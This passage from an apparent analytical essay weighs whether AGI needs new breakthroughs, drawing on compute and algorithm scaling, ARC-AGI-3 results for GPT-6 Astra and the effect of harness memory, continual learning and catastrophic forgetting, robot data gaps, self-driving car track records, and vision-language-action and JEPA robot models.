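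Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated these slopes from very few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one small-scale experiment, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of an older one. If that held for the largest models, Ord's figure of a million would fall to a thousand. The reply also disputes how long the cost of extra thinking will last, since the price of reaching a given ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. But Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

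Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before scaling became expensive. The best ECI score has since risen from 153 to 174 in a year, so the limit is not yet visible. But developers also improved their data and enlarged pretraining, and they rarely disclose how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, so the rise does not refute him. His calculation assumes a fixed method, and on that assumption it is good evidence for premise 2. It is weaker evidence about AGI because researchers keep improving the method.

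### When computing slows down

The value of new ideas depends on how fast computing grows. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. A thousandfold gain then takes about 3.4 years (ln 1000 / ln 7.5), compared with about 7.5 years without better algorithms.

The second column of results assumes that spending levels off after 2030. It uses computing growth of 1.3-fold a year because chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. This is a little pessimistic for the first few years, while new chips are still adding to the existing stock.

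| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to a thousandfold gain if computing grows 2.5-fold | If computing grows 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 26 |
| 1.6-fold | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 3-fold | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Threefold algorithmic progress saves about four years at the present rate of growth in computing, and about 21 years after the slowdown. Forecasts for 2030 can therefore rely largely on chips already planned, but forecasts for the 2040s depend on a continuing supply of better methods, even if no single breakthrough is missing.

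The table treats the two rates as independent, which is probably too optimistic. If the best methods pay off only at large scale, slower growth in computing will slow algorithmic progress as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. As long as *A* is below *T*, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once *A* reaches *T*, better algorithms don't raise capability until developers get more computing. The same paper also considers the more hopeful possibility that researchers may have favoured methods that suit large scale because they expected computing to grow, and might look for different ones if the supply were fixed. There is little evidence either way, because computing has grown throughout the period researchers have studied.

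### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from controlled experiments at much larger scale. A developer could train models with the standard recipes of 2017, 2022 and 2026 on the same series of computing budgets, up to nearly the size used for real products. Repeating the runs with only the data changed, and then with only the algorithm changed, would separate the effects of the two, which current estimates combine. If the newest recipe's lead kept widening with scale, Gundlach and colleagues' explanation would be right. Companies could also publish how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, which would show whether Ord's slopes still apply.

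A slowdown in computing would provide a test even without their cooperation. If growth in the computing used to train and run models fell by half and the ECI kept rising 14 points a year, better ideas and data would have to explain most of the progress. If the ECI instead rose proportionally more slowly, progress would have depended more on computing than the efficiency estimates suggest, and forecasts that extend the present trend into the 2030s would need later dates.

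## Learning unfamiliar tasks and remembering what was learned

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to expose bigger models' inability to learn an unfamiliar task from very little experience. He argued that scaling adds skills without making the next one easier to learn, which implies that scores should have stayed low as models grew. Scores stayed low for about five years, then rose extremely fast.

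### The first two versions

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. Language models without reasoning training did badly however large they became, and according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that was still true in March 2026.

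In late 2024, reasoning models began to score much higher than earlier models on ARC Prize's benchmark. The foundation released a harder second version in March 2025, but models soon scored well on that too. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The early part of this rise did not persuade Chollet. In January, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that "we still need new ideas", such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. They thought AI could reliably automate a task only if its training data covered the subject and the answers could be checked. They said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation belonged to "the realm of science fiction".

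They also suspected that models had been trained on too many similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning used the benchmark's number for each colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbers nor ARC-AGI.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words or cultural symbols and rely only on ideas that small children already have, such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside.

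The foundation tested the games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished it. The widely repeated claim that humans solve 100% of the games refers to this threshold. A typical person would fail some of the games, although Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026), a news digest, reported that people solve every one on the first try.

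The score measures how few actions a player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished it, and *a* is the number the AI took, the AI's score for the level is

S = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If people need 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Only moves in the game count, so the AI can think for as long as it likes. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so an AI that plays the first three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

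The squaring makes middling scores look worse than they are. An AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score only 63%. Scores near zero are harder to explain this way. Finishing just the first of five levels at human pace earns nearly 7%, so an average below 1% means a model rarely got even that far at a reasonable speed.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| 2026 | Model | Score | What the model could carry from turn to turn |
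|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.37% or 0.50% | Its own replies |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Its own replies |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Its own replies |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Its own replies |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Its own replies |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Its own replies |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Its earlier reasoning as well |
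| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The two launch figures come from different sources, and the difference between them is not important here. Pure Signal AI Intelligence reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini in launch week, while the foundation's April paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how the spring's models failed, using 160 replays and the reasoning behind them. Most often, a model identified what a button did but never worked out what it was for. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. In a game labelled ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and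 never recovered.

Astra's notes on another game, s5i5, show what had changed by September. The game has coloured mechanisms that lengthen, shorten and rotate, and Astra invented a shorthand for them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reproduces some of it. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 one back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. The order presumably matters because one mechanism can block or move another. Another note, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", lists where to click for each operation. Clicking on (59,11), for example, seems to lengthen the colour-14 mechanism.

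With a plan, a list of controls and a record of the current lengths, Astra could turn each step of the plan into clicks without working out the game again. Marcus saw these symbolic world models as vindication of his views.

When ARC Prize let Astra keep its earlier reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, because it thought even an AI that solved a game might need to explore much more than a person. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

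### What the scores show

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed goals and fully predictable rules, unlike the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation had already said at launch, before this result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet also said then that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards it, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Both statements still seem right.

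Developers may have trained their models on imitation games. They had over five months, and the foundation's paper warns that an agent trained on enough lookalikes could score well without becoming more general. The private games were deliberately given different mechanics from the public ones, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Results from other models give the suspicion some support. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle does not always carry over to another. But models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% by mid-November, and Astra also improved greatly at mathematics, which training on imitation games would hardly explain.

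Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which summarises a report in The Decoder. The summary does not give his new date. The change is still important evidence, because he had built the test to show what scaling could not do and had written in January that new ideas were needed.

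If the X in premise 2 is the ability to learn a small, unfamiliar task quickly, the premise is now false or out of date. OpenAI has not explained how much of Astra's improvement came from scale and how much from new methods, but either way the ability already exists, so it doesn't depend on a future discovery.

### The same model with a better memory

Astra's two scores in September came from the same weights. ARC Prize changed only the harness, the software that controls what the model can see and remember.

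The standard harness carries the model's visible reply into the next turn but discards its private reasoning. If Astra works out that a lever controls a door and doesn't include this in its reply, it has to work it out again. OpenAI's harness keeps the private reasoning between turns and condenses the older parts when the record gets too long. This harness raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with OpenAI's.

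Memory made more difference than additional thinking. With its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in OpenAI's. Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from having a continuous record of the game.

TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored without this help. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a huge improvement. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so Astra was not the only model limited by poor memory.

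ARC Prize originally kept harnesses out of its official scores because people can put their own intelligence into them. In an early experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's harness is less open to this objection because it uses general features that any developer can switch on and, as far as ARC Prize's description shows, contains no advice about games.

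A game takes a person a few minutes, but a job can last for decades. When Astra's session ends, the record of it is lost unless somebody saves it, and the model's weights are unchanged.

### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers have practical reasons for freezing a model's weights before release. Millions of people share the same weights, so a lesson from one conversation would affect all the others, and private information could leak from one customer to another. A separate set of weights for each customer would avoid this but cost far more to run. Users could also teach the model bad habits. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because people had got it to repeat racist remarks. Finally, developers test a particular set of weights for safety, so later changes make those tests less informative.

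These problems are mostly about engineering and cost. Catastrophic forgetting is more fundamental, because it would remain even if a model had a single trusted user.

A spam filter with two weights can show how this happens. The filter checks whether a message contains a link and whether the sender is unknown, then adds the weights of the features it finds. A total of 1 means spam and 0 means harmless. Suppose the filter was trained on spam that always had both features, and both weights ended up at 0.5. It then correctly scores such messages 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

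Next, the filter trains only on harmless messages that contain links and come from known senders. They score 0.5 and should score 0, so training lowers the weight for links to 0. It doesn't change the weight for unknown senders, because none of these messages has that feature. The filter now scores the new messages correctly, but the old spam scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, halfway between harmless and spam.

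The filter could have done both tasks. With a weight of 0 for links and 1 for unknown senders, it would get every message right, and training on a mixture of old and new messages would find those weights. It forgot because training reduces the error on the current examples, regardless of the effect on others. A language model has billions of weights, most of which contribute to many skills at once, so the same thing can happen on a much larger scale.

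There are several partial remedies:

- **Replay** mixes old examples into the new training. It works well, but the developer has to keep the old data, and the training takes longer as the number of skills grows.
- **Penalties** discourage changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. DeepMind researchers published a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. In the spam filter, a penalty of this kind would hold the weight for links somewhere between 0 and 0.5. It would never raise the other weight to 1, so the filter would merely trade errors on one task for errors on the other.
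- **Adapters** freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones for each task. The old skills are safe because the developer can remove the extra weights, but a hundred adapters are a hundred separate lessons, and it is hard to combine them into one more capable model.

### Continual backpropagation

Sutton is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital reports that he thinks catastrophic forgetting can be cured with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that he and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in *Nature* in 2024. They developed it for a related problem called loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually loses the ability to learn new ones. They showed this loss by training a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the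 2,000th, about the same as that of a much simpler model without hidden layers.

The researchers traced this partly to the network's starting weights. They are random, so at first the network's units (its simple computing elements) respond to many different things and some of them are likely to be useful for any new task. Long training uses up this variety. Some units stop responding to anything, while others become almost impossible to change. Continual backpropagation keeps restoring the variety:

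1. The network learns from the latest example in the ordinary way, by adjusting every weight a little to reduce the error.
2. The algorithm updates a running score for each unit, based on how strongly the unit responds and how large its outgoing weights are. A unit that hardly affects the rest of the network gets a low score.
3. It exempts units that it has replaced recently, since they have had no time to become useful.
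4. It replaces a tiny fraction of the remaining units, those with the lowest scores. Each replacement gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb the network until training finds a use for it.

If the fraction is 1 in 10,000 and the network has 1,000 eligible units, the algorithm replaces one unit about every ten steps. With this change, networks kept learning through thousands of tasks.

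But a network that can always learn something new may still forget what it learned before. The scores reflect recent use, so the algorithm could replace a unit that stores an old, rarely needed skill. The 2024 experiments tested whether networks could keep learning, but not whether they remembered. Sutton's claim about forgetting is therefore a prediction about what he can develop from the algorithm, which he and colleagues tested on networks far smaller than a modern language model. Sutton and Javed want a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and stays coherent on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, and they are still far from building it.

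### What "big world" adds

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, that the world is too complex for any agent to represent fully, is a reason to think agents need to keep learning even if the world's laws never change. Suppose a learner can store only one number and has to predict a quantity that is 0 for 100 days, then 10 for 100 days, then 0 again, and so on. The best fixed prediction is 5, which is wrong by 5 every day, so the average squared error is 25. A learner that predicts yesterday's value is wrong by 10 once every 100 days, so its average squared error is 1. Constant updating beats the best fixed prediction, even though the pattern never changes, because the learner is too small to store the whole pattern.

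The example supports continual updating, but it doesn't show that the weights have to be updated, because a fixed program that writes yesterday's value in a notebook would do equally well. The dispute is therefore about whether a notebook can hold everything a worker learns on the job.

### Notes, long contexts and search

Developers have three main substitutes for lasting learning. The simplest is to keep everything in the context window, the text a model can process at once. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words. Someone who reads, writes and hears a total of 30,000 words a day would accumulate 6.9 million words in a year of 230 working days, enough to fill about nine such windows. Longer text also requires more computation.

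Retrieval keeps the record outside the model. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each passage, along with the current question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then copies the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's into the context window. This works well for facts, such as a customer's delivery address. It is less reliable when the useful memory has little in common with the question, as when an engineer is reminded of a failure in a completely different machine.

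Agents can also write their own notes and tools. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Such programs are more useful than written notes because they store a procedure that works, and another copy of the model can run them immediately.

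However, notes preserve mistakes too. Opus 4.7 played worse on the second level because it carried over its false theory about clicking. A person can make the same error, but an agent that starts each day by reading its notes may find it harder to notice a mistake in them, especially if it no longer has the evidence it based the note on.

### Updating weights during use

Researchers do update weights during use, mostly for one task at a time. In test-time training, a program receives a new puzzle, makes many variants of its examples by rotating them or swapping colours, and trains briefly on these variants before it answers. Chollet and colleagues report that this method produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions. Those scores were 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The updated weights are used for only one puzzle, so forgetting does no harm,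 but learning doesn't build up from one puzzle to the next.

Making the lessons last is harder. In 2025, researchers at MIT tested a method called SEAL, in which a language model rewrites a new passage as training material and then trains on it. When the model then answered questions without seeing the passage, it got 47% right, compared with about 33% when it had trained on the passage alone. But as the researchers added more passages one after another, the model got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

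In November 2025, Google published an experimental neural network design called Nested Learning, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. The slow parts are meant to keep old knowledge while the fast parts absorb new knowledge. Google tested the design on models much smaller than those in its products.

Frequent retraining is the closest thing in commercial use to a model that remembers what it learns. The coding company Cursor reported in 2025 that it retrained its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. This helps with a narrow task that produces millions of judgements a day. It would not teach the model how one company likes its accounts done, because the model is trained on feedback from all users together and a single firm produces far too little of it.

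According to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has argued for over a year that models lack basic learning abilities, this gap was still limiting them at work in November 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". An editor gradually learns a client's taste from hundreds of small corrections, and few clients could fully describe that taste in writing. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI will automate AI research first and that the faster research will then supply the missing abilities.

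### How much experience machines need

Comparisons of sample efficiency often confuse the data a system trains on with the experience it needs to learn a new task after training. Machines need far more training data than people do, but on one measure they have recently come to need less experience than people to learn a new task.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language before adulthood, or in training | Under 100 million words heard by age 13 | About 11 trillion words (Meta's Llama 3, 2024) |
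| Actions to finish a level of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game | The human baseline | About half the baseline (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Cost per game | About $13 in fees | About $340 |

Llama 3 trained on over 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. This comparison exaggerates children's advantage a little, because Llama 3 also learned dozens of languages, programming and much of the world's recorded knowledge, while children also learn from sight and touch and inherit something from evolution. But the human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information, so evolution cannot have passed on a large store of knowledge, though it may well have passed on a better way of learning.

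Neural networks do not always need so much data. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card and solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Nobody has shown that this approach can learn a language, but it suggests that the need for so much data comes more from present training methods than from neural networks themselves.

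By Chollet's own standard, Astra's result in the games is therefore less complete than it looks. His definition includes what a system starts with, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions in the game, not the trillions of words the system was trained on beforehand. Joscha Bach's test of intelligence, which is to learn better than people do from far less reading, is even further from being met.

This may not matter much for many jobs, because a developer pays for training once and can then run millions of copies. The shortage of data is more serious for tasks with no large record to train on, such as the movements a robot has to learn.

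Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the test, or about $342 per game. That is about 27 times what ARC Prize paid a participant per game attempted, before bonuses. At that price Astra would fail the cost condition for high-level machine intelligence even though it plays better, but falling prices will probably allow it to meet the condition without a discovery.

### Whether notes are enough

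Those who think lasting learning needs a new method can point out that catastrophic forgetting has gone decades without a general solution. They can also argue that much expertise is hard to put into words. For example, a radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans could not write notes that would let a newcomer match her the next day.

The opposing view is that better memory aids and regular retraining will be enough. The best evidence for it is Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9%, which came from a change in record-keeping when many people would have expected it to require a change in the model. Capable models also need fewer notes than a human newcomer would, because a model that already knows accounting only has to record how a particular firm differs from others.

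The second view has largely prevailed for work that fits into a context window. The evidence is much thinner for jobs that last months or years, and complaints from daily users suggest that something is still missing. The answer may well differ between jobs, with notes being enough for a paralegal but not for a video editor.

A good test would give three copies of a model the same job for a year. One would keep notes, another would lose its notes every week, and the third would keep notes and also update its weights. New human employees would do the job alongside them. Halfway through, the employer would change some of the rules, and at the end the models and the people would all repeat tasks from the first month. If the copy that only kept notes improved as steadily as the people did, lasting learning would no longer be a candidate for the missing breakthrough. If it levelled off after a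 few weeks while the people kept improving, Sutton would have a strong case. The third copy would show whether present methods of updating weights can close the gap or whether they make the model forget what it learned earlier.

Long video games would be a cheaper substitute, since some take a hundred hours and depend on lessons from the beginning. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a game it has never seen, and he still considers people much quicker at this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently doesn't regard games as the last obstacle. His forecast about games is easy to check, but its success would be little evidence about learning unless someone also counted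 the hours of play, since an AI could win by practising far longer than any person.

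## Acting in the physical world

Robots lag behind software for three reasons. The first is that their mistakes can be permanent. An AI that loses a video game can start again, but a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage. The second is that physical practice is slow. A language model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems at once, while a robot learning to handle a glass needs someone to put the glass back after every try. At two minutes a try, one robot working day and night would take almost four years to make a million attempts. The third is a shortage of data. People have been writing for millennia, but hardly anyone has recorded the movements, forces and touch sensations of everyday work.

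### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the warehouse robot company Ambi Robotics, estimated the size of this shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Reading the 11 trillion words that trained Llama 3 would alone take 87,000 years at 240 words a minute without stopping. Training a robot requires video together with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest dataset of this kind reported by August 2025 held about one year of data.

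Companies have collected data much faster since then. Generalist AI, a robotics company, reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, the company would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. But nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do. A robot can start from a model that can already recognize a cup, and children become good with their hands in under ten years.

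Goldberg considers four sources of data. Remote operation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task such as folding a towel, is slow and takes skill. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but much less well for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or contact shape determine whether a glass stays in the gripper. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture is very hard.

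Goldberg prefers the fourth source of data, robots that already do paid work. Ambi's sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. General-purpose robots don't exist yet, so they can't collect data this way, and he proposes starting with narrow jobs and expanding into similar ones. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sensible. He accepts Sutton's argument that general learning methods will eventually outperform the alternatives, and doubts only that this will happen soon.

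### What happened to self-driving cars

Goldberg's other example of a working fleet is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. The promise of self-driving cars is also the best documented in robotics, because company executives gave dates for when the cars would arrive.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy | About 2017 | Privately owned Teslas still need a supervising driver |
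| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced taxis with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not yet |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Limited service from 2022, abandoned in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About 51,000 a day in California in September 2026 |
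| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small fleet in a few cities |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has tracked 20 such predictions that executives made up to 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he reports that 18 of the dates had passed and that none of those predictions had come true, even late.

Ordinary driving has proved easier for self-driving cars than handling rare situations. They encounter red lights on every trip, but rarely a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. In November 2025, an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past such a truck outside Brooks's house in San Francisco, and he stood in its way to protect the truck's driver. Brooks thinks any human driver would have turned around.

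Rare events also make safety hard to prove. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without one before it can be 95% confident that its cars are safer than human drivers.

Identical cars can also fail together, whereas human drivers tend to make different mistakes in different places. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some stopped to ask a remote worker for confirmation. So many asked at once that the staff fell behind and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

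Waymo has nevertheless grown quickly. Its service was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the best recent figures, which come from California's regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September. Over the third quarter, its cars there drove 33.3 million miles and had 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles. California counts any contact, however minor, so this rate can't be compared directly with human drivers' rate of police-reported accidents. Waymo's own comparison, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

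The same data suggest that the cars depend on people far less than Brooks thought. He wrote in January that remote workers were believed to help every few miles. In California, the cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles, though some requests may not involve a stop.

Tesla is a long way behind Waymo, which drives a million miles in California in three days. By July, Tesla had reported 380,000 miles without anyone supervising in the car, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). An American drives about that far in 30 years, and plenty of people go that long without a serious crash. Tesla's total had passed one million miles by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

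Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The crashes were less serious than that number suggests. According to the Turkish site Webtekno, in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and the two that caused injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver.

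No self-driving system works everywhere. Waymo's cars stay inside mapped areas, which the company is gradually enlarging. In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas, about the size of Tesla's whole Houston zone (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, before it had begun driverless tests on the city's freeways (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It also stopped all freeway driving for more than two months this summer.

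A driverless taxi service within a city mostly did not require a new breakthrough. Waymo opened a small one to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so the basic method existed by then. Waymo spent the next six years working on rare events, cheaper sensors, new cities and remote support. Better neural networks from other areas of AI helped, but Goldberg has heard that Waymo combines them with older engineering methods based on geometry and physics. The executives were wrong because they underestimated how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a reliable service. Their mistake weakens the case that AGI will come on schedule as long as no discovery is missing. Nobody has built a car that can drive on any road without a map or remote help, and doing so may still require a new idea.

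### From instructions to movements

Cars mostly try not to touch anything, whereas a useful household robot has to touch things all day. The most common approach to general robots is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the robot's commands as one more kind of language for a model to learn. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a recent example in detail:

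1. A vision-language model receives the camera image and an instruction, such as "put the shoes away", and converts them into an internal summary.
2. A second network receives this summary and the current position of the robot's joints.
3. This network starts with random numbers in place of the next few movements and corrects them in five steps.
4. The robot carries out the movements, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

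To train the second network, developers mix a recorded movement with random noise and teach the network which direction leads back to the recording. If the right movement is 10 cm forward and the random starting value is 5 cm, the correction is +5 cm. Each of the five steps applies a fifth of it, so the value goes from 5 to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The random start is useful because there is often more than one good movement. If half the recordings go round a vase on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight into the vase, but starting from noise lets the network settle on one side.

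Xiaomi's team made up for the shortage of robot data by having people do chores with handheld grippers fitted with cameras. This produced over 100,000 hours of recordings, which a separate AI model labelled in about two weeks. The team trained its robot model on these recordings, then on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots.

The team varied the amount of gripper data from none to 20,000 hours and tested the robot on four tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, tidying a table and tidying a sofa. The robot had practised these tasks, but never in the test rooms or with the test objects. It succeeded 26% of the time without gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours.

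Those last two results imply that each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the failures. If that trend continued, cutting failures from 25% to 1% would take about 15 more doublings, or over 70,000 years of recordings. This is close to Goldberg's figure, though the calculation is crude because it extrapolates a long way from four tasks. A model twice the size also did slightly better with the same data, at 79%, and robots that practise on their own might improve faster. The experiment gives some support to both camps, since more data clearly helps but collecting more of the same kind may not be a practical way to make a robot reliable.

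### Predicting before acting

LeCun proposes giving robots a world model through the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. His company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to pursue this research. The clearest test so far is V-JEPA 2, which his former team at Meta released in June 2025. It works in three stages.

First, a network called an encoder learns to summarise video as lists of numbers. Training hides part of a clip, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels. If the encoder gave every clip the same summary, prediction would be easy but the summary would be useless. To prevent this, the developers take the target summaries from a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

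Next, the developers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on robot videos that include the robot's actions. The predictor takes the current summary *z* and a possible action *a*, and predicts the next summary, P(*z*, *a*).

Finally, the robot receives a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a summary *g*. For a single step, the robot looks for the action that minimises

|P(*z*, *a*) − *g*|

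which is the distance between the result it expects and the result it wants. It tries many random actions in its predictor, keeps the best, tries variations on those, and repeats this a few times. Then it makes one move, looks again and makes a new plan.

V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video but only 62 hours of robot video. In two laboratories not in its training data, robots using it picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. However, planning took about 16 seconds per action, the robots needed pictures of the intermediate goals, and performance depended on the camera's position.

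*H-VLA* (2026) and *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), which presents a model called VLAct, report similar tests of vision-language-action models.

| System | Task | Training data | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Four household tidying tasks | 20,000 hours from grippers, plus robot data | – | 75% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Simulated kitchen work | 100 demonstrations per task | 80% for single actions | 32% for new combinations of actions |
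| H-VLA | Picking up bottles, passing one between two arms, lifting a pot | 150 demonstrations, after broader pretraining | 93% | 66% with new scenes or objects |
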